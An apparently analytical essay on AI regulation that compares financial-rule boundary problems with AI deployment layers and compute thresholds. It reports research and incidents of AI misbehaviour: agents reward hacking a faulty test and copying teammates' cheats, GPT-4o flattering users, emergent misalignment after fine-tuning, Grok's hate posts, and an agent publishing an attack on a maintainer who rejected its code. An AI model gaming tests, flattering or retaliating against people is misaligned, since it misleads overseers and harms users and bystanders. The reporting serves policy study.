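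The move also depended on the government. Chicago Booth notes that the online lenders relied almost entirely on the support that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give to the mortgage market. A lender without deposits struggles to fund a 30-year loan itself, so it needs a buyer for the loan. A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), found that shadow banks could replace traditional banks for loans that were easy to sell on, but much less for loans that the lender had to keep. Rules can therefore push out only activity that someone else is able to take on.

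The market shares overstate how much risk moved. When Fannie Mae buys a mortgage, it takes on most of the risk that the borrower will default, whether a bank or an online lender made the loan. The larger change was in which companies dealt with borrowers and which of them might fail in a downturn.

### Interest on stablecoins

A current American dispute concerns stablecoins, digital tokens that companies issue and try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer holds reserves, such as US Treasury bills, and earns interest on them. Banks feared that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins if issuers passed this interest on. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) explains that Congress responded in the GENIUS Act of 2025 by barring issuers from paying interest, but did not bar other companies, mainly crypto exchanges, from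 doing so.

The ban's wording is narrow. According to *GENIUS Act*, a briefing by the law firm Dechert, it covers payments by an issuer to a holder "solely in connection with" holding, using or retaining the coin. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, shares revenue with the exchange Coinbase. Coinbase pays rewards to customers who hold USDC, which for them is much like receiving interest from Circle. Daodu (2026), in *What Is a Stablecoin Reward*, traces the rewards through both companies to interest from the Federal Reserve.

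Coinbase was paying rewards on USDC years before the Act, so Congress did not push the payments from issuers to exchanges, and this is not an example of the boundary problem. Congress put the duty on issuers when an exchange was already making the payments that worried the banks.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and now some stablecoin issuers, tried to close the gap in February 2026. Its proposal would have presumed that an issuer was breaking the ban if it had an agreement to pay interest to an affiliate or related company that in turn had an agreement to pay holders, though the issuer could try to prove otherwise. Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act* identifies two targets, Circle's arrangement with Coinbase and a similar one between Paxos and PayPal. A&O Shearman's *OCC issues proposed rules to implement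 the GENIUS Act* reports that the OCC chose a presumption because it could not identify most of the possible arrangements in advance.

The final rule, issued on 21 October 2026 and effective 18 January 2027, dropped the presumption. The American Bankers Association complained that the rule would "preserve the status quo for crypto platforms", contrary to Congress's intent to protect local lending. The Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group, replied in effect that the presumption had gone beyond what Congress wrote. Both have a point, since the Act names issuers but was meant to protect deposits.

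Press accounts of the final rule differ in emphasis. Roll Call reports that exchanges still cannot pay rewards merely for holding or using a stablecoin, and that the OCC will judge other activities case by case. EconoTimes' *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism* (2026) stresses that the rule omits the proposed limits on platforms' rewards. The rule's effect will depend largely on which rewards the OCC challenges after January.

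A broader crypto bill, the Clarity Act, could settle the matter. The Senate version would tell regulators to define which rewards are allowed, excluding any that are economically equivalent to interest on a bank deposit. The test would be what a payment does rather than who makes it. Regulators could also stop previously allowed rewards if small banks lost deposits on a serious scale. But the Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously* (2026). In mid-November, Daodu was still asking whether it could pass before January (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

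### Why regulators keep choosing the old layer

Of five common explanations, limits on legal authority have the best evidence, because agencies put them in writing. The FCC proposed labels for AI in broadcast ads but not streamed ones because its authority was over broadcasting. Similarly, *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) lists banks and several kinds of issuer among the firms the stablecoin rule covers, but not exchanges as such. The OCC could try to reach Coinbase's rewards through the issuer that funds them, but its critics argued that even this exceeded the statute.

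Definitions that tie rules to existing technology are also well documented. The US law on election ads named broadcast, cable and satellite, and the EU's old telecoms law covered the "conveyance of signals". The American caps on interest applied to bank deposits, which legally do not include shares in money market funds. Such wording keeps a rule on an old layer once lawmakers have put it there. It is harder to establish why they choose narrow wording. Some probably fail to foresee the alternative, while others may leave it out to reach a deal.

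Regulators may choose size limits because size is easy to measure, but the evidence for this motive is thinner. A firm's size is easier to check than the danger it poses, and compute thresholds for AI models have a similar appeal. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* suggests closer supervision for hedge funds above a certain size, but its stated aim is to keep funds small enough to be allowed to fail. It acknowledges in a footnote that this kind of limit makes activity cluster just below the ceiling, and adds that some trading activities already have such rules. The clustering is a reason for caution about such limits, but it does not prove that regulators chose them for convenience.

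The role of incumbents is mostly conjecture. A regulator already has inspectors, reporting forms and legal powers for the firms it licenses, so adding a duty there is easier than starting with firms it does not yet oversee. The stablecoin dispute complicates the usual account that incumbents keep rules in the old place, because the banks wanted tighter limits on their new competitors. Williams (2026), in *Bank-approved yield language teeters as Senate weighs CLARITY*, reported that senators were considering whether to offer the banks' preferred wording. Incumbents may still welcome rules on their own layer if the rules are light or keep competitors out. Goodhart and his co-authors observe that large international banks rather liked Basel II, a set of capital rules that did not constrain them in the boom.

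The remaining explanation is that lawmakers write rules after one prominent incident and aim them at the technology involved. British banking shows how strongly a crisis affects the timing of a law. In the early 1970s, much of the country's property lending came from "fringe banks" outside the main controls. They collapsed with the property market in 1973, the Bank of England organised a rescue, and Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979. The crisis led lawmakers to cover the new layer, though only after the damage. That incidents also make lawmakers aim at the wrong layer remains conjecture. The American law of 2002, written in response to television attack ads, fits this explanation, but it is only one example and could easily have been chosen because it fits.

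### When a rule on the old channel is still worth having

Whether a shift in risk matters depends on the rule's purpose. Bank regulators mainly want to stop important banks from failing, so they may be pleased when a dangerous loan goes elsewhere. Foreign banks rather than British ones financed Canary Wharf, the huge London office development, and Goodhart and his co-authors recall that British regulators were relieved. The developer went bankrupt in 1992. The regulators had not prevented the bad loans, but they had less reason to worry about the banks they supervised.

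A rule can also continue to govern the activity that stays with regulated firms. Banks still made half of new US mortgages in 2015, and the loans that a lender must fund itself were particularly hard for non-banks to take over. Regulators have some indirect influence over unregulated firms too, because those firms often depend on regulated ones for payments and credit.

Risk that moves outside the controls can still come back to the public. This happened with the British fringe banks, which were outside the controls until the authorities felt they had to rescue some of them. Moving the risk also doesn't help when a rule is meant to protect people rather than institutions. For example, a fake video deceives a voter just as well on a streaming service as on broadcast television.

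For harms of that kind, a regulator has to count cases on both sides of the boundary. Seru (2019), one of the economists behind the mortgage study, argues for analysing a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together. Suppose a rule prevents 50 cases of harm in the regulated channel and causes 20 more outside it. The rule is worth having if it doesn't cost too much. If it causes 60 more outside, it has made things worse. The regulator's own figures would show the same improvement in both cases because they cover only licensed firms.

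## Where is the behaviour of an AI product determined?

A rule is attached to the wrong layer only if a different layer controls the harm, so identifying a mismatch requires knowing which layers change what an AI product does. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one layer, hold the others fixed and measure the result. Failed updates also provide evidence, because the company responsible usually investigates what it changed.

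The word "behaviour" can refer to a system's *capability* (what it can do), its *disposition* (what it tends to do) or its *exposure* (whom its output reaches). Different layers of the deployment stack govern each.

| Property | In the doctors' notes software | Layers with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether it can follow a long consultation with several speakers | Model training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, inference compute |
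| Disposition | Whether it guesses when the recording is unclear | Post-training, fine-tuning, system prompt, surroundings |
| Exposure | How many patients' records it writes, and who checks them | Distribution, product, deployer, user |

### Post-training: the flattering GPT-4o

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

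The cause was in post-training, which uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

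OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Results on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

The company then fixed the product at two layers. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

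This is good evidence that post-training can change a disposition across a whole product, since the flattery appeared with the new version and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old one. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up signal, because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not publish measurements for each.

### Fine-tuning: bad code and bad advice

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Williams and colleagues warn. It can also change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the new training data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.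 On eight chosen questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or harmful in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Betley's team trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same flawed code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the context made the difference, because a helpful assistant might well write flawed code for a teacher but would not secretly give it to someone who trusted it.

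*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested the second control with GPT-4.1 and found that the result depended on how the questions were worded. The model still behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded as if someone were preparing material for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording.

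Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in other fields in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. The same happened with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation. After the model had learned from insecure code, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment on the team's tests.

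A later replication, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), fine-tuned models on medical, financial and sports data, then asked each one 168 questions on other subjects, eight times per question. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. These figures cannot be compared directly with the original 20%, because the questions and grading differed, but they show that the effect does not depend on fine-tuning on computer code.

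An AI product's behaviour also depends on the model that a downstream modifier starts from. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models' answers before and after fine-tuning, question by question. The fine-tuned models tended to do badly on the same questions as the original pre-trained models, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.3 for average harmlessness scores. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. But different training data produced different patterns in the same model, so the starting model does not determine the outcome on its own.

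It is still uncertain how often ordinary commercial fine-tuning causes broad misalignment. Most of the experiments used artificial data that was deliberately wrong. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues got a more worrying result with chemistry answers from a public question site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more.

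### System prompts: two Grok incidents

A system prompt is much easier to change than a model. The Decoder (2025) reported that an edit on 14 May 2025 to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, led the chatbot to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Grok raised the subject in public replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit got around the company's review process, and xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see each change.

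A worse incident followed in July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update late on 7 July added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. For 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers then ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see which matters, and traced the behaviour to three lines. These were instructions to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, the lines made Grok echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

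xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Musk's own account was different. In a post of 12 July, quoted by Maginative, Musk described spending several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and failing because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that xAI had edited the prompt a few days earlier to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and concludes that its training probably played a role as well.

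Both accounts could be partly right, because the same system prompt can be harmful on one model but not another. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt made from the first two of xAI's three lines. Neither the unmodified model nor a version fine-tuned on secure code became misaligned. A version fine-tuned on insecure code, with a prompt during training that told it to be evil, gave misaligned answers at an especially high rate. This doesn't prove that Grok's training was at fault, because GPT-4.1 is not Grok and the experiment did not include threads full of extremist posts.

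Another of their experiments measured the effect of a system prompt more precisely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added a system prompt telling the model to answer in a template resembling computer code, the figure rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from under 2.1% to 31.2%. The prompt asked for nothing harmful, but it resembled the insecure code from which the model had learned to do harm. A developer that tested this model without the product's system prompt would probably have approved it.

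### An agent's configuration file

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source scaffolding that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), reproduces the configuration file that the agent's anonymous operator later supplied.

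The file, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality in plain English. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, never stand down when it is right, and not be an asshole. It contains no instruction to harass anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator said they usually sent the agent messages of five to ten words and did not review the post before it appeared.

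The Decoder reports that OpenClaw's standard template invites the agent to revise the file as it learns, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. The combative tone may therefore have come from the operator, the template or the agent's own edits. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single upstream developer could see everything the agent was doing.

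Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The evidence for blaming the file is circumstantial, because there is no run of the same agent with the standard file for comparison. But the incident makes the role of each layer unusually easy to distinguish. The models provided the ability to research and write, the file probably made an attack more likely, and access to a blog and to GitHub, the site where programmers share code, gave the agent an audience.

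### Scaffolding and inference compute

The evidence so far concerns disposition, but scaffolding and inference compute mostly change capability. The usual measure of their effect comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). To compare very different improvements, such as giving a model a web browser or letting it attempt a problem many times, the paper expresses each as an equivalent increase in training compute.

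Suppose a developer improves a model after training it, and its score on some test rises. The *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times as much training compute a bigger model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. For example, a model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

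Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Many added almost nothing to training compute but a great deal to the compute needed each time someone used the model. In one case, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submitted the best, which produced a gain of more than 26 for about 200 times the inference compute. An agent scaffold produced a gain of more than 10 on a coding test for about 80 times the inference compute. Such improvements complicate rules that use training compute as a trigger.

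These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often could calculate only a lower bound from other people's results. The gain also depends heavily on the task. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. So a gain of 5 on one test doesn't mean a product is as good overall as a model with five times the training compute.

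Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare scaffolds for coding agents, and some of the effects look huge at first. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison that ran the same models with a scaffold designed for software work and with a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the first and 34% with the second. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 46% and 12%.

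The scaffold seems to matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results for several scaffolds on a test of fixing real software bugs. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range may be narrower because better models need less help, but it also covers fewer scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three newer models on a harder set of tasks and found little difference between scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

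Even where the scaffold barely changed a model's score, it could change how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. GLM-5.3's usage was about the same with all three scaffolds.

The type of work also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether the same models rank in a similar order under different scaffolds, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.852 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web. The low figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577, but it suggests that on some tasks, a buyer who picks the top model from a league table may be picking the one that best suits a particular scaffold.

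### Surroundings: what agents learn from each other

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, where each agent can read the others' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how this affects an agent's willingness to cheat, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told the agent not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any task it could not complete properly. Getting past the faulty test anyway counted as cheating.

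When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. The models' trained parameters were the same in every case, but 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In those teams the first cheats arose naturally, so some of the gap might be due to some problems being easier to cheat on. A later experiment ruled this out by controlling what was in the record. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

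That 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, and the main reason seems to be a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The sentence was true and didn't tell agents to cheat. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone with this sentence in their instructions, while 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence.

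In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Seeing this record may partly suggest to agents that cheating is allowed and partly show them how to do it. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but 82% still cheated if it came afterwards.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without any label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This happened on only one of the two problems. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

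The model still made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cautions that how models compare may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not measure how often cheating occurs in real companies.

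The company that builds or runs the team of agents controls these conditions, which is awkward for a regulator. That company writes the acceptance rule and decides what the agents can see of each other's work. A developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%.

### Exposure

The damage a harmful disposition does depends on how widely the model is used. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of 10,000, a hospital that uses it for 20,000 notes a year can expect two such mistakes a year. OpenAI's first post about the GPT-4o update, preserved by Longterm Wiki, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them asked one question a week, the same error rate would produce 50,000 dangerous answers a week.

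The product's design also determines who sees an answer. GPT-4o flattered people in private conversations, while Grok's replies on X were visible to users who had never asked it anything. This exposure can be the quickest thing to change. xAI stopped Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July, before it had finished repairing the system, which ended the harm regardless of whether the fault lay in the prompt or the model.

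An upstream developer that runs its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has considerable control over who is exposed to it. A developer that sells access to its model can limit or cut off a customer but may know little about the people the customer serves. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, it has almost no control over who uses the copies.

It is hard to tell from a model alone who might be harmed and how. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that one general-purpose model can help to screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. Each use puts different people at risk in different ways. The uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for many of the harms.

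### Why no layer has a fixed percentage

It would help lawmakers to know what share of a product's behaviour comes from the model and what share from the software around it, called the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) carefully estimated how much of the variation in coding agents' ability came from the model, how much from the scaffold, and how much from the fit between a particular model and a particular scaffold.

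| Results included | Model | Scaffold | Fit between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 109 runs that used one disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| Only models and scaffolds tested in several combinations | 81% | 14% | 5% |

The scaffold's share ranges from 14% to 38%, depending on which results are included. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 0.3% to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model because it analyses a different outcome, whether an agent solves a given task. Task difficulty accounts for 32% of the variation in that outcome, and most of the rest is unexplained.

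These figures could all be correct, because the share of variation a component explains depends on which products are in the sample. If every company used the same scaffold, the scaffold would explain none of the differences between their products, even though none of the products would work without it. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that changing the scaffold typically moved a model's score by 15.6 percentage points, while changing the model within one scaffold typically moved the score by 12.0. But it warns against reading these as causal effects, partly because teams tune their scaffolds to particular models. It also found that repeat entries with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points.

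Those percentages measure success at coding, not flattery or cheating. Dubiński and colleagues' results for GPT-4o illustrate a deeper difficulty with dispositions like these.

| Share of misaligned answers | No system prompt | Code-template system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |

The system prompt alone adds nothing to the rate of misaligned answers, and the fine-tuning alone adds less than 0.4 points. Together they add 22.3 points, so at least 21.9 points come from the combination. One can fairly attribute all of the harm to the fine-tuning, since the original model gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. One can also attribute at least 98% of it to the system prompt, since removing the prompt eliminates that share of the misaligned answers. The two shares add up to almost 200% because both include the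 harm that occurs only when the layers are combined.

A regulator could therefore prevent nearly all of these answers by acting on either layer. The percentages don't show which company would have noticed the fault or which could have fixed it more cheaply.

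## Does training compute still identify the models that matter?

Lawmakers cannot repeat such experiments on every model before deciding which ones need supervision. The EU and several US states have instead chosen to use training compute, which a developer can calculate from its own records. Training compute still identifies most of the companies that build the strongest models, but it is less reliable for identifying individual models, because some small models have become very capable and large ones have become common.

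### From purpose to model

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated "AI systems" and had no separate rules for models. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that the proposal assumed each system had a particular purpose. That purpose determined the duties. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set requirements modelled on product safety law for a list of high-risk uses. For example, software for ranking job applicants would be high-risk regardless of how it worked.

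OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating. ChatGPT had no single purpose, and other companies could build products on its underlying model. Product makers opposed leaving all the duties with whoever sold the finished system, saying they could not answer for faults in someone else's model. Model developers replied that they could not answer for risks that arose only in other companies' products. Lawmakers also believed that some risks came from the model itself, whatever its use. They added a second set of duties for general-purpose AI models and put the Commission, rather than national authorities, in charge of enforcing them.

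This moved part of the Act's trigger from the product layer to the training layer. It also made the Act's scope harder to define, because a supplier can state what a product is for, but whether a model is "general-purpose" is a matter of degree. Developers wanted to know in advance whether the rules covered them, so the Commission set a numerical criterion.

### The current thresholds

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Result |
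|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP | Can generate language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose model, with duties such as documentation |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Must be a general-purpose model | Presumed to pose systemic risk, with duties to monitor it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | "Frontier" model and developer |
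| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | "Frontier" model and developer |

The two European compute thresholds have different legal force. The lower one comes from Commission guidelines and is only indicative, so a model above it can still fall outside the rules if it does one narrow task. The higher one is in the Act, and a provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks (Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act). The provider can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law addresses, but under the Act this should succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also add a model below the higher threshold to the systemic-risk category. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson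 Sonsini, 2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

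### A worked example

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

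6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10% below the EU's systemic-risk line. With about 17 trillion tokens, the same model would be over it.

A trained model no longer adjusts its parameters when it answers, so an answer takes only about 2 × *N* operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the developer lets the model reason for 100,000 tokens, the answer takes 2 × 10^16, or 100 times as much. The true multiple is somewhat higher, because long texts need extra work that this formula leaves out. The model may solve problems that it failed before, but its training compute is still 9 × 10^24 operations. After 450 million such answers, the model would have used as much compute for answering as for training, but the compute used for answering would not count towards the threshold.

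Other improvements have a similar effect. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5. A gain of 5 would make the example model score like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

Meyers and colleagues point out that the developer of a model just below the compute threshold has no duty under the Act to report serious incidents, even if people die after using a product built on that model. If the product isn't on the high-risk list either, only the product's provider has to report, under general EU market surveillance law.

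### What the thresholds miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute no longer works as a proxy. Nobody had shown that models above 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold, and its successor o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, considers it likely that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each used fewer than even 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold would probably miss them too.

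These models owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning. New York's definition counts the compute used for that training, which answers part of the objection. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation than pre-training does, so two models with the same total training compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

Developers and regulators may also disagree about the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include:

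- the compute that another model used to write synthetic training data
- a failed training run that the developer restarted from an earlier point
- an experimental technique that brought no improvement
- the everyday running of a model that keeps learning after release

New York's definition does not directly address any of these questions, and in the worked example the answers could decide the model's legal status. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from early 2025 that post-training used 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute. If the 9 × 10^24 covers only pre-training, a 10% share for post-training brings the total to exactly 10^25, and a 20% share brings it to 1.125 × 10^25. A developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the narrower count, and two states with the same threshold could classify the same model differently.

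Distillation creates a further gap. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a small "student", which learns to give similar answers with a fraction of the compute. Meyers and colleagues argue that the student may inherit the teacher's risks while falling below the threshold that the teacher exceeded. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the student as part of the teacher's life cycle, but only if the same provider trained both.

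The New York State Senate's original bill defined a frontier model to include any model distilled from one, and the version the governor first signed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra. The amended definition does not mention distillation, and JD Supra notes that California's law does not explicitly cover it either.

The evidence on distillation is weaker than the evidence on o1-mini. Meyers and colleagues reason from how the technique works and do not measure how many dangerous abilities a student model keeps. They wrote for CERRE, a think tank. Two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the project, and both sell access to AI models.

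### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper Meyers and colleagues summarise, want to use training compute as an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Defenders of thresholds do not claim that a model at 1.1 × 10^25 is dangerous and one at 9 × 10^24 is safe. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. People also tend to use them more widely and rely on them more. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, but can test for dangerous abilities only afterwards.

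The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. A law could apply to models with a specified dangerous ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for that ability. Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users, which is simple, hard to manipulate and closely related to how many people a fault could affect. But a regulator learns the number only after release, nobody can count the users of downloaded copies, and a model with few users could still help one of them build a weapon.

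How well the filter works depends partly on how many models it catches.

| Threshold | Models identified in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 201, and possibly 126 more | None given |
| 10^25 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | Grok-3, and possibly Claude Opus 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027; over 200 by the start of 2030 |

All the counts come from Epoch AI, and The Stack reported the first. The forecast for 10^25 is from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the forecast for 10^26 is from Epoch AI. The counts are now well over a year old. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 line within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold,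 but it had not committed to doing so.

Epoch AI's list shows that a training-compute threshold can include weak models and miss stronger ones. The list includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that reached 10^25 but whose test scores Epoch AI treats as near the bottom of the range for models that size. It omits o4-mini, a far more capable model from 2025. Raising the threshold would remove models like Inflection-2 but still leave out o4-mini.

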